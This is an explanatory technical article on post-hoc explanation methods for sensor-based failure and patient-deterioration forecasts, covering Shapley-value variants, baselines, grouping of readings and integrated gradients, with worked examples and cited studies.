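# Post-hoc explanation of sensor forecasts in industrial failure prediction and healthcare monitoring

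## Sensor forecasts and explanations made after the fact

Post-hoc explanation of sensor forecasts is a branch of machine learning that explains individual predictions by models that forecast trouble from streams of measurements. In industry, these models predict breakdowns of pumps, engines and trucks from readings such as vibration and temperature. In hospitals, they use heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs to predict that a patient will soon get seriously worse. Many of the models are neural networks or combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees, so nobody can understand how they work by reading them. Developers therefore run a separate procedure on the finished model that produces an explanation of its output, such as which sensors raised the forecast and over what period. The engineer or clinician receives this explanation with the warning.

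### Channels, windows and horizons

Sensor forecasts are made from a multivariate time series, which is a set of quantities measured together repeatedly over time. Each quantity is a channel. For example, a pump with a vibration sensor and a temperature sensor, each giving one reading a minute, produces a series with two channels. The series has no natural end, so a forecasting model uses only the most recent part, called the window. A 60-minute window of the pump's data holds 120 numbers. The horizon is how far ahead the model forecasts, for instance 30 minutes.

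A nurse who records vital signs every hour produces a slower series. Here is an invented ward patient, alert, breathing room air and with a normal temperature, over a four-hour window:

| Time | Heart rate (per minute) | Breaths (per minute) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Oxygen saturation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 78 | 14 | 132 | 98 |
| 09:00 | 81 | 16 | 127 | 97 |
| 10:00 | 85 | 17 | 121 | 97 |
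| 11:00 | 89 | 19 | 115 | 96 |

A model might turn these 16 numbers into the chance that the patient will need intensive care within 24 hours.

In *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning*, Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025) studied a centrifugal pump at a petrochemical company in Qatar. Sensors recorded its vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and electrical current every minute. The researchers summarized each channel's window by its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and slope, which gave the model 25 inputs. With a 60-minute window, their random forest (a vote among many decision trees) caught 69.2% of coming warnings 5 minutes ahead, but only 48.6% at 30 minutes. With a 120-minute window, it caught 65.6% at 30 minutes. Each test had only 30 to 40 true warnings, so the size of this improvement is uncertain.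 Still, it makes sense that predicting problems that develop slowly would require a longer window.

### What the models forecast

Maintenance planners often want to know a machine's remaining useful life, the forecast time or number of operating cycles before it fails. This is closely related to the probability of failure. *SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) divides the future into equal periods and uses a model to estimate the hazard for each, which is the chance that the machine fails in that period if it has lasted until then. Suppose the hazards for the next four weeks are 10%, 30%, 50% and 100%. The chance that the machine is still running at the start of each week is then 100%, 90%, 63% and 31.5%. Adding these up gives a remaining useful life of about 2.8 weeks, and the same figures give a 37% chance of failure within two weeks. The two outputs can still need different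 explanations, because a sensor reading that raises only the third week's hazard shortens the remaining useful life without changing the chance of failure within two weeks.

Hospital models mostly forecast the probability of an event within a fixed period. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Kotula, Martin and colleagues, 2025) defined deterioration as death or a direct transfer from ward to intensive care within 24 hours. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (Gim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepiCARS, a device approved in South Korea that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest within 12 hours for patients in intensive care. It issues a new score from 0 to 100 whenever a vital sign or laboratory value enters the record.

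Other models forecast the readings themselves. *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) predicts the future course of vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care. Because the output is a whole curve, users who want a forecast explained need to say which part of the curve they mean. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) represents the input window as a grid of *d* channels by *b* time steps, and the forecast as a grid of *d* channels by *h* time steps. Users ask about single cells of the forecast grid (why is the value at 15:00 so low?) or about its overall trend, but many existing methods give one explanation for the whole forecast. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) also criticize this in *NVExplain*, and their method scores every past time step separately against every future one.

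A predicted reading can also be compared with the actual one to detect anomalies. If a model of the healthy pump predicts 60 °C and the sensor reads 71 °C, the gap can trigger an alarm. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance*, a 2026 review, describes how engineers also estimate remaining useful life from the way the model's error grows over time. Explaining an anomaly alarm means identifying which channel deviated from its prediction and why the model predicted a different value.

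### Readable models and post-hoc accounts

Some warning systems need no separate explanation, because a person can retrace the calculation. The standard hospital example is NEWS2, a widely used early warning score. *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) sets out the rules on one chart. For example, 21 to 24 breaths a minute scores two points and a pulse of 91 to 110 scores one, and the nurse adds up the points. The invented patient above scores zero at 08:00 and at every hour after that, because each reading stays inside its normal band, even though all four channels are drifting the wrong way. Gim and colleagues list this among the score's limits, since it weighs each vital sign separately and doesn't account for the trajectory of a reading or the interplay between organ systems.

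Models that do pick up such patterns are usually harder to read, so post-hoc methods are used to explain their outputs. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) reserves "interpretable" for models such as decision trees and linear regression, whose logic a user can trace from input to output. It uses "explainable" for opaque models that come with an account generated after the decision. The most common kind is an attribution, which gives a score to each input or group of inputs. SHAP is a family of attribution methods that estimates each input's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

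ISO/IEC (2025) concede in their technical specification on the subject that the field uses its terms inconsistently. The boundary of post-hoc explanation is also unclear. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, trained a random forest on second-by-second vital signs and extracted 3,198 IF-THEN rules from it. Statistical pruning cut these to 389, and 180 remained after clinicians reviewed the rules and the team retrained the system. An alert goes off when every condition in any one rule holds, for instance when blood pressure is trending down while heart rate is trending up. The table above has the same form. A clinician at the bedside can read the rule that triggered the alert without reading all 180.

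Wichrowski, Ostrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Explainable Semi-Supervised Methods in Multivariate Time Series Analysis*, add an "intermediate" category for partly readable models. Even so, their "white-box" group includes a 2020 system that monitors structures by their vibrations. In that system, one procedure detects an anomaly, and a decision tree then identifies the sensors responsible. One could equally call the tree a post-hoc explanation.

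### One forecast or a whole dataset

An explanation can cover a model's general behavior or a single forecast. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) defines a global attribution as a property of the model alone, while a local attribution also depends on the input. In a model of patient outcomes, a global method gives age one importance score, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

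An input's importance across a dataset is easy to confuse with its importance to a single prediction. For the pump in Qatar, Alghtus and colleagues ranked their 25 inputs by importance across the dataset. For the 60-minute window, the variability of flow ranked first, followed by the temperature trend and the average pressure, with vibration mostly further down. This ranking is useful to someone deciding which sensors to maintain, but close to useless to an engineer responding to one alarm, because that alarm may have come almost entirely from vibration.

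Researchers also build global rankings from local scores. Kotula and colleagues used a model that combined medical terms from patients' notes with their measurements. They computed an attribution for every term at every time step, summed these over time steps and hospital stays, and gave extra weight to rare terms. "Chemotherapy" and "dialysis procedure" ranked among the most predictive. Summing discards the timing, and since the scores can be positive or negative, a term that raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others can have a total near zero.

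### Why time series are harder than tables

Asking what each input contributed to a prediction makes sense for separate facts, such as a loan applicant's income and age, but less so for sensor readings, which largely repeat their neighbours. A pump's temperature at 10:14 is almost the same as at 10:13 and 10:15. If a procedure tests each reading by replacing it with an average value, the forecast may barely change for any single minute, because the neighbouring readings carry the same information. Every minute then looks unimportant, even though the hour as a whole determined the forecast. The replacement also puts a sudden jump into the temperature curve that no real pump would produce. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) notes how hard it is to define meaningful alterations of this kind. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that general-purpose explanation methods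 often miss the effects of order and history because they treat observations as independent.

Sensor channels can also carry overlapping information. When a pump works harder, its flow, current and temperature may all rise together. A model can get the same information from any of them, and which one it uses may depend on chance during training. A forecast for one channel may even depend mainly on another. Kreuzer and colleagues altered the inputs of a forecasting model on a seven-channel electricity dataset and found that one channel affected the forecasts for two others more strongly than those channels' own past values did.

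Some evidence appears only across several readings. The trend in the patient's table is alarming even though no single row is. Wang and colleagues tested how much trends matter by removing them from their model. They measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen moment before an emergency above a randomly chosen quiet one. In an outside dataset, it fell from 0.83 to 0.80. The loss is modest, so simple summaries of the readings provide most of the signal in this case.

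Attributions over time points can be uninformative when a model relies on rhythm. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small network by hand to distinguish slow waves (about one cycle per second) from fast ones (about four), so they knew exactly how it worked. An attribution over time points highlighted points at regular intervals, which gave the viewer very little information, while one over frequencies identified the single frequency that mattered.

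They then examined a model that infers heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. In one sample, the model was off by less than one beat per minute, and the frequency scores highlighted the heart's own rhythm. In another, it was off by almost 27 beats, and the scores highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those of movement. Deleting the top 3% of frequency components shifted the model's output by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. That comparison somewhat favors frequencies, since removing one frequency changes every reading in the window. But the two samples show a kind of error that a list of important seconds would probably not have revealed.

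A forecast can be clearly explained and still be inaccurate. *FreqLens* (2026) presents a model that attributes its forecasts to periods such as the daily cycle. On an electricity dataset, those periods accounted for 98% of the forecast, but the model's error was more than four times that of a less interpretable model.

### Four questions

When someone asks whether an explanation is any good, they may have any of these in mind:

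- **The model:** does the explanation describe what the model actually computed? This is faithfulness.
- **The machine or patient:** does it point to the root cause, the component or illness behind the abnormal readings?
- **The next step:** does it tell the user what to check, repair or treat?
- **The decision:** do people decide better with it than without it?

According to Abgrall and colleagues, engineers who build models usually care about the models' inner workings, for debugging, whereas clinicians care about clinical relevance. Problems arise when an explanation that answers one group's question well is taken to answer another's.

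In the example of the pump with two sensors, the model forecasts a failure, and the explanation attributes most of the forecast to rising temperature. Even if the explanation is faithful, meaning the model did rely on temperature, the pump may be fine and the afternoon just hot. In the Qatari data, a "warning" meant that some reading had passed the 95th percentile of its own history, and Alghtus and colleagues saw temperature warnings cluster in warmer periods. Better modelling doesn't remove the problem. If the pump also has an outdoor thermometer, a good model will subtract the effect of the weather from the pump's own temperature. Outdoor temperature then gets a high importance score, which correctly describes the model even though outdoor temperature holds no information about wear. Haufe and colleagues call such an input a suppressor variable, and they cite results showing that many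 popular methods, including SHAP, assign importance to these variables.

Suppose the heat does come from a worn bearing. The engineer knows which part is at fault, but not whether to stop the pump now, grease the bearing, or run at half load until Saturday. Karazian and colleagues argue that attributions are only descriptive here. They instead propose counterfactual explanations, which identify small changes to the inputs that would have led to a longer forecast life, and they allow changes only to things an operator can control. This restriction helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a change will address the fault. For example, aiming a fan at the temperature sensor would improve the forecast without reducing the wear on the bearing.

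Finally, even sound advice, such as cutting the load and inspecting the bearing, may change nothing, because the engineer might have done the same after the alarm alone. An explanation can also do harm when the alarm is false. In the 5-minute test of the Qatari model, 27 of the 45 warnings were right and 18 were false. A post-hoc method would produce a list of sensors for all 45, and an engineer who was persuaded by every list would open up a healthy pump 18 times.

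## Shapley values: dividing a forecast among sensors and moments

SHAP attributions come from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one contributes. For a forecast, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the forecast and what the model would output without any inputs.

### The formula

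Suppose a model gives a pump a 70% risk of failure, based on a vibration sensor and a temperature sensor. With fewer readings, its output would be lower:

| Readings available | Failure risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Vibration only | 30% |
| Temperature only | 20% |
| Both | 70% |

Together, the two readings raise the risk from 10% to 70%, or 60 percentage points. Adding vibration first raises the risk from 10% to 30%, or 20 points. Adding it after temperature raises the risk from 20% to 70%, or 50 points. Vibration's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 35 points. Temperature adds 10 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 25 points.

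For a model with $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the members of $S$ come before $i$ and everything else comes after. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

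Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, list four requirements that only this formula meets:

- The scores add up to the whole difference (efficiency).
- Two inputs that always contribute equally receive equal scores (symmetry).
- An input that never changes the output receives zero (dummy).
- If an output is the sum of two other outputs, each input's score is the sum of its scores for those two (additivity).

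The scores don't show how inputs work together. Vibration alone adds 20 points and temperature alone adds 10, so the other 30 appear only when the model has both. The formula splits these equally, giving vibration 35 points and temperature 25. A model without this interaction, in which each input always adds those amounts, would get the same scores. But a normal temperature reading would lower the forecast by 40 points in the original model and by only 25 in the second.

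### What "not knowing" a reading means

Most models can't run with an input missing. To find the output for "vibration only", the software has to replace the temperature reading with another number. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, such as zero or the channel's average. The software can also take values from a background dataset, a sample of past records. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) uses a background of 500 records to explain alarms at a small working water-treatment plant. It keeps the readings that count as known, copies the rest from each record in turn, and averages the model's outputs.

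Borrowed values can combine into situations that would never occur. In the electricity forecasts that Hertel and colleagues study, replacing each input separately can put Friday noon right after Monday midnight, or a temperature of 30 °C in winter. The training data contain no such inputs, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, and the Shapley formula averages those outputs in with the rest.

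The alternative is to choose replacements that fit the readings already known. If the pump is vibrating hard, the software fills in temperatures that usually go with hard vibration. Franco de la Peña and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One assumes that the channels follow a joint bell curve, and the other gives more weight to past records that resemble the present one. Both require estimating how the channels depend on each other, which is difficult when there are dozens.

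### A sensor and its exact copy

The two ways of filling in can give very different explanations of the same forecast. Suppose two thermometers, A and B, sit on the same bearing and always show the same temperature. The model calculates the failure risk from A and ignores B. The risk is 20% at the average temperature and 50% at today's temperature, so there are 30 percentage points to divide between the thermometers.

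| Known reading | Risk if the missing reading is filled in independently | Risk if the missing reading is filled in from the other sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 50% | 50% |
| B only | 20% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |
| **Score for A** | **30 points** | **15 points** |
| **Score for B** | **0 points** | **15 points** |

When the software fills in A independently of B, knowing B doesn't change the forecast, so A is credited with all 30 points. If the software instead fills in A from B, knowing either sensor changes the forecast by the same amount. Whichever sensor comes first then adds 30 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 15 over the two possible orders.

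Independent filling shows which inputs the model uses. If an engineer unplugs B, the forecast stays the same, so B's score of zero is correct. Filling in from the other channels shows which readings carry information about the forecast. Someone deciding whether the plant could manage without thermometer A would want to know that B holds the same information. Hertel and colleagues call the first approach "true to the model" and the second "true to the data".

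The split of 30 and 0 is the faithful one. A developer who saw 15 and 15 might waste time looking for code that reads B when none exists. Real channels are rarely exact copies, but a pump's flow, current and temperature are correlated enough to cause a milder form of the same problem. A chart of SHAP values is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the software filled in missing readings.

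### The cost of trying every subset

Two inputs have four subsets, and each further input doubles the number. A window with 50 channels and 50 time steps has 2,500 cells and therefore $2^{2500}$ subsets. That number has 753 digits, so no computer could run the model on every subset.

Tree-based models such as random forests are an exception, because TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly. Methods based on a neural network's gradients also avoid running the model on subsets of the inputs, but they require access to the network's internals. Otherwise, the usual solution is sampling. PermutationSHAP puts the inputs in a random order, reveals them one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and repeats this for several orders. KernelSHAP runs the model on random subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression's coefficients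 are the estimated Shapley values.

Even sampling can be slow. Each electricity forecast by Hertel and colleagues uses 2,184 inputs. Explaining one forecast with ten random orders, each run forward and backward with 100 sets of replacement values, requires 4,368,000 model runs, which took eight minutes on a machine with a graphics processor. If explaining a warning from the Qatari pump model took as long, the explanation would arrive after the trouble had started, because the model forecasts only 5 minutes ahead.

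Sampling also makes the scores noisy. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, explained a neural network that detects bank account takeovers from a customer's history of logins, payments and settings changes. The median history had about 139 events, which gives roughly $7\times10^{41}$ subsets, and they sampled 32,000. When they repeated the calculation ten times, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.71 times their average, so an event that looks important in one run may not in the next.

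### Merging readings into groups

The other way to save time is to give one score to a group of readings. A window of 50 channels and 50 time steps has 2,500 readings, but if each channel counts as a single player, the number of subsets falls to $2^{50}$. That is still about a quadrillion, so most methods combine grouping with sampling.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues group the water plant's readings by moment, by sensor, or by stage of treatment, such as filtration. The plant has six stages, so grouping by stage leaves 64 subsets, few enough to try them all. An operator then learns which stage raised the alarm score, but not which of its valves or meters did.

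**TimeSHAP** scores recent events separately and merges older ones into a block with a single score. To choose the block, it splits the history in two, calculates exact Shapley values for both parts from four subsets, and moves the dividing line back in time until the older part contributes less than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median history shrank from about 139 events to 14, and Bento and colleagues could calculate exact values for 58% of histories, up from 10%. The variation between runs also fell, from 1.71 to 0.98 times the average score, but this is still high for scores an analyst is supposed to act on.

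A model's past inputs need scores because, in these results, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the fraud score on average. In one case, the transaction under review contributed almost nothing, while a change to the account's settings four events earlier contributed 48 of the score's 84 points.

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) criticizes TimeSHAP for assuming that old readings matter least, since an anomaly can occur anywhere in a series. This is slightly unfair, because TimeSHAP measures the old block's contribution before merging it, but it measures only the total. If a patient's blood pressure reading from twelve hours ago raised the forecast and the one from ten hours ago lowered it by the same amount, the two effects would cancel, and TimeSHAP would merge both readings into a block with a score near zero.

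**WindowSHAP** merges neighbouring readings wherever they are in the series. It comes in three versions:

- The stationary version cuts every channel into segments of equal length.
- The sliding version compares one segment with the rest of the series, then moves the segment along and repeats the comparison.
- The dynamic version starts with each channel in one piece and keeps halving any segment whose score exceeds a threshold.

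Nayebi and colleagues tested these on three models of hospital patients. For one, which predicted recovery from brain injury using 62 variables over 120 hours, merging every ten hourly readings cut the processing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. They also altered the highest-scoring readings and measured how much worse each model's predictions became, assuming that altering truly important readings does more damage. WindowSHAP matched or beat KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP in almost every comparison. For a model predicting dangerous pressure inside the skull, altering WindowSHAP's highest-scoring readings did more than twice as much damage. But the tests used only 50 cases per model.

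Dynamic WindowSHAP's explanations are also easier to read. For one intensive care patient, KernelSHAP scattered positive and negative scores over the heart rate series. Dynamic WindowSHAP divided the series into two halves, with the earlier half, when the heart rate was lower, counting towards survival and the later half towards death. Nayebi and colleagues consider this more rational, and it is what a doctor would expect. However, merging readings always smooths the scores, so a simple explanation is weak evidence that the model itself works simply.

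**GroupSegment-SHAP** (Kim and Park, 2026) merges readings across channels as well as over time. It measures how strongly each pair of channels depends on each other in the training data, including in nonlinear ways, and groups related channels. Within each group, it cuts the series wherever it detects a change in the readings' statistical distribution. Each block of related channels between two cuts is one player. For ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with 12 channels of 1,000 readings each, this reduced 12,000 readings to about 32 blocks.

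Kim and Park compared their method, GroupSegment-SHAP, with five others on data about human movement, an electricity transformer, heart recordings and share prices. They deleted the readings that each method scored highest and measured how much the model's error grew. It grew most with GroupSegment-SHAP on all four datasets. Every method was allowed the same number of model runs, which favors methods with few players. KernelSHAP had to spread its runs over every cell, from 220 cells in the share-price data to 12,000 in the heart recordings. The comparison is fair for a user with limited time, but it doesn't show that large blocks would still do best if time were unlimited.

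They also planted patterns in artificial data and checked how well each method found them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the planted pattern and the highlighted cells was 0.40 for GroupSegment-SHAP and 0.32 for the next best method. GroupSegment-SHAP's overlap was well short of complete even though, as Kim and Park acknowledge, the test may favor it because the planted patterns were themselves blocks of related channels.

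GroupSegment-SHAP's speed gains depend on the data. It was on average 3.38 times faster than TimeSHAP on the transformer dataset, but on the heart recordings it took 2.4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.25 for WindowSHAP.

Grouping readings seems to matter much more than exactly where the cuts fall. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of cutting up a series, using five datasets and four types of classifier. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the method of choosing them, and equal segments usually did as well as any others. Kim and Park's results partly support this. On the transformer data, their full method scored 25.9 in the deletion test. Replacing their cuts with equal segments lowered the score to 23.3, while treating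 every channel separately lowered it to 18.2. With separate channels, equal segments scored 20.8, better than Kim and Park's cuts.

### Models that can forecast with inputs missing

Shapley values are difficult to use with models that can't handle missing inputs. One solution is to train a model that can, as Hertel and colleagues did with SHAPformer, which forecasts electricity demand and prices. SHAPformer is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it combines its inputs by weighting each one. Setting an input's weight to zero removes it completely, so there is nothing to fill in. During training, the software hid each group of inputs at random half the time, and the model learned to forecast as well as it could from the rest.

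The demand forecasts use 13 groups of inputs: the demand on each of the past seven days, and one group each for the hour, weekday, month, holidays, temperature and precipitation. SHAPformer runs on all 8,192 subsets of these groups, so it computes their Shapley values exactly, without sampling.

| | Demand data | Price data | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time per explanation** | | | |
| SHAPformer | 0.60 s | 0.73 s | 21.9 s |
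| Ordinary Transformer with WindowSHAP | 3.5 s | 5.9 s | 7.8 s |
| Ordinary Transformer with PermutationSHAP | 484 s | 789 s | 1,124 s |
| **Forecast error** | | | |
| SHAPformer | 265.9 MW | 33.00 €/MWh | 0.060 |
| Ordinary Transformer | 263.1 MW | 35.79 €/MWh | 0.059 |
| **Training time** | | | |
| SHAPformer | 3.5 h | 0.4 h | 10.6 h |
| Ordinary Transformer | 0.3 h | 0.2 h | 0.9 h |

Accuracy barely drops, and it improves on prices. Most of the speedup comes from grouping, since the version of WindowSHAP in the table uses the same groups and is more than 130 times faster than PermutationSHAP. Training on hidden inputs makes explanations another six to eight times faster on the real data. On the artificial data, which has a 14th group and needed a larger model, SHAPformer is slower than WindowSHAP. The number of subsets doubles with each added group, so a plant with 44 sensors couldn't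 use this approach without merging most of them or going back to sampling.

Because the artificial data came from a known formula, Hertel and colleagues could calculate the correct attributions. SHAPformer's average error was 0.016, compared with 0.049 for WindowSHAP and 0.056 for PermutationSHAP. But the correct attributions describe how the data were generated, and the ordinary Transformer may have learned to rely on different inputs. If it did, a method that correctly identified those inputs would be marked as wrong. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

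They nevertheless argue that SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data, because a model trained with some inputs hidden learns to use whichever of several related channels is available. In the two-thermometer example, such a model would forecast well from either A or B, and a score of 15 each would describe how it responds when one is missing. That seems right for the case of a missing thermometer, but when both are present, the model could still be using A alone, and the Shapley values wouldn't reveal it.

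SHAPformer also can't explain a model that is already in use. A hospital with an approved deterioration alert would have to train a new model, and the explanations would describe the new one. This matters because models with similar accuracy can rely on different inputs. The forecast errors of SHAPformer and the ordinary Transformer differed by only 1%, but SHAPformer relied most on the previous week's demand, while the Transformer relied more on the hour and the day of the week, according to both PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP.

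Another approach builds Shapley values into pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The network learns to output attributions with its predictions, so they don't have to be calculated separately each time. The attributions can also guide training so that the network relies more on informative readings and ignores noise. However, the attributions are then predictions too, and can be wrong even when the forecast is right.

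### How groups and baselines change the answer

In the pump example, vibration received 35 points and temperature 25. These numbers depend on treating each channel as a single player. Suppose an analyst divides the vibration readings into two half-hours. The two half-hours and temperature each add 10 points on their own, and the remaining 30 points appear only when the model has all three. The formula splits those 30 points equally, so each player receives 20 in total. Vibration's total rises from 35 to 40 and temperature's falls from 25 to 20, although neither the model nor the forecast has changed.

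If vibration were cut into 60 one-minute pieces and temperature left whole, temperature would get only about half a point of the shared 30, giving vibration 49.5 points in total and temperature 10.5. Cutting both channels into the same number of pieces would restore the original 35 and 25 in this example. Methods that cut some channels more finely than others, such as dynamic WindowSHAP, can therefore shift credit between sensors through the cutting alone.

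Each sensor's score also depends on whether the analyst groups readings before or after the calculation. Many industrial systems calculate a score for every cell and then add up the scores for each sensor, which gives the 40 and 20 above. Franco de la Peña and colleagues group first, which would give 35 and 25 in the same example. Both are legitimate Shapley values, but for different sets of players.

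Each segment has only one score, so software that colors individual time points on a chart needs a rule for assigning that score to the points. Giving every point the segment's full score makes long segments look more important than they are. Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing the score by the segment's length, as WindowSHAP already does, generally improved explanations when segments differed in length.

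The baseline can change the answer even more than the groups do. The 10% starting point describes an average pump. Suppose the engineer wants to know why the risk is higher than it was yesterday, when the pump was just as hot but vibrated normally. With yesterday's readings as the baseline, the risk starts at 20% and vibration raises it to 70%, so vibration receives all 50 points and temperature none. Both explanations are correct, but they compare today's pump with different baselines. An engineer who doesn't know which one the software used could easily conclude that the heat is harmless.

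Zeros can carry information for a classifier, even though zero is a popular baseline because it seems to represent the absence of information. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, gave all-zero series to classifiers trained on 49 datasets. The classifiers should have been unsure if zeros carried no information, but in 42 cases they were more than 95% confident.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim then wrote a simple program whose workings they knew. It estimated the frequencies of two waves in a series and checked whether their sum was above a threshold. They explained its outputs using various baselines and measured how closely the scores matched the true attributions, with 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the exact opposite:

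| Baseline | Match with the true attributions |
|---|---|
| All zeros | −0.17 |
| Average of the training series | 0.71 |
| Each training series in turn | 0.91 |
| A series close to the threshold | 0.91 |

The all-zero baseline produced a misleading explanation. Using every training series as a baseline worked well but took about 100 times as long as using a single one. The recommended baseline is one for which the model is undecided, so that the scores explain why the output fell on one side of the threshold.

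This result depends on what the user wants explained. The "true" attributions compared each wave's frequency with half the threshold, so a baseline near the threshold was bound to do well. When Le Nguyen and Ifrim instead asked why the sum of the frequencies was greater than zero, the all-zero baseline scored 0.92. Likewise, an engineer who sees a forecast of 40 days of remaining useful life should decide whether to ask why it isn't 90, the usual figure, or 45, last week's forecast, and choose baseline readings to match.

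In other studies, the choice of baseline made less difference. Papadeas and colleagues found that zero and the average usually gave equally good explanations, and that the average was mostly better when they differed. For Kim and Park's method, replacing the average with zero lowered the deletion score on the transformer data by only 4%. Such gaps can be small partly because developers often rescale each channel to an average of zero, which makes the two baselines nearly the same.

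Some inputs have no sensible baseline. If the software uses an ordinary working day as the baseline, the holiday input scores zero on every ordinary working day, even when the lack of a holiday keeps the demand forecast high. Similarly, a valve that is normally open would score zero whenever it is open, even when it should have closed.

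## Gradients, masks and local models

Calculating Shapley values requires replacing readings and running the model again. For a neural network, calculating the gradient takes less computation and also shows what the output depends on. Software can do this in a single pass back through the network. The gradient contains a slope for each reading, which is how fast the forecast would change if that reading moved slightly.

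### Why a slope can miss the cause of an alarm

Suppose a pump's failure risk depends only on its vibration $v$, in millimetres per second:

$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{3-v}}$$

A pump's predicted risk of failure is 12% at a healthy vibration of 1 mm/s. Today the pump vibrates at 10 mm/s and the risk is 99.9%, so vibration clearly caused the alarm. But the risk is so close to its ceiling that another 1 mm/s would add only 0.06 percentage points. The slope at this point is about 0.0009 per mm/s, so a gradient score would make vibration look almost irrelevant.

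Developers can partly avoid this by explaining the raw score that the model computes before converting it to a probability. However, networks also have flat regions inside them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the slope is exactly zero, although only the input could have raised the output.

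Random forests are even less suited to gradient methods. Their output is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient methods therefore can't explain the Qatari pump model, which is a random forest.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the slope at many points between a baseline and the actual input. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the integrated gradient of input $i$ is

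$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. The integral is the average slope along the way, and the term in front is the distance that input $i$ travels.

For example, let $F=x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3). The points on the path are $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$. The slope for $x_1$ is $x_2=3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and $x_1$ changes by 2, so its score is 3. The slope for $x_2$ is $x_1=2\alpha$, which averages 1, and $x_2$ changes by 3, so its score is also 3. The scores add up to the output, 6. Multiplying each input by its slope at the end of the path would give scores of 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output.

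Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. With a baseline of 1 mm/s, the vibrating pump's score is therefore 88 percentage points.

Shapley values add up in the same way, but they can divide the credit differently from integrated gradients. If water flows through two pumps in a row, one able to move 1 litre per second and the other 3, the flow is the smaller of the two capacities. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give the weaker pump all the credit, while Shapley values give each pump half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. An engineer looking for the bottleneck would probably prefer the answer from integrated gradients.

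Integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, however many inputs there are. This makes them practical for a window with thousands of readings, but they still have the difficulties that come with needing a baseline.

### Versions for time series

With an all-zero baseline, every reading shrinks by the same factor along the path. If the readings are in their original units, the halfway point could represent a patient with a heart rate of 40 and a body temperature of 18.5 °C, where the model's gradients may be meaningless. The peaks and dips also stay in the same places, so the calculation doesn't show how the model responds when the pattern breaks.

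*TIMING* keeps random stretches of the window at their true values and shrinks only the rest. It draws new stretches at each point on the path, which adds very little computation. An explanation takes about 0.04 seconds. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in the forecast.

The main test used a model that predicts death and MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from about 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. The researchers set the highest-scoring readings to zero one at a time and added up the sizes of the changes in the model's output, because removing all the readings at once would have let those that raised the risk cancel out those that lowered it. After 50 readings, the total was 0.366 for TIMING, 0.342 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.204 for the best masking method.

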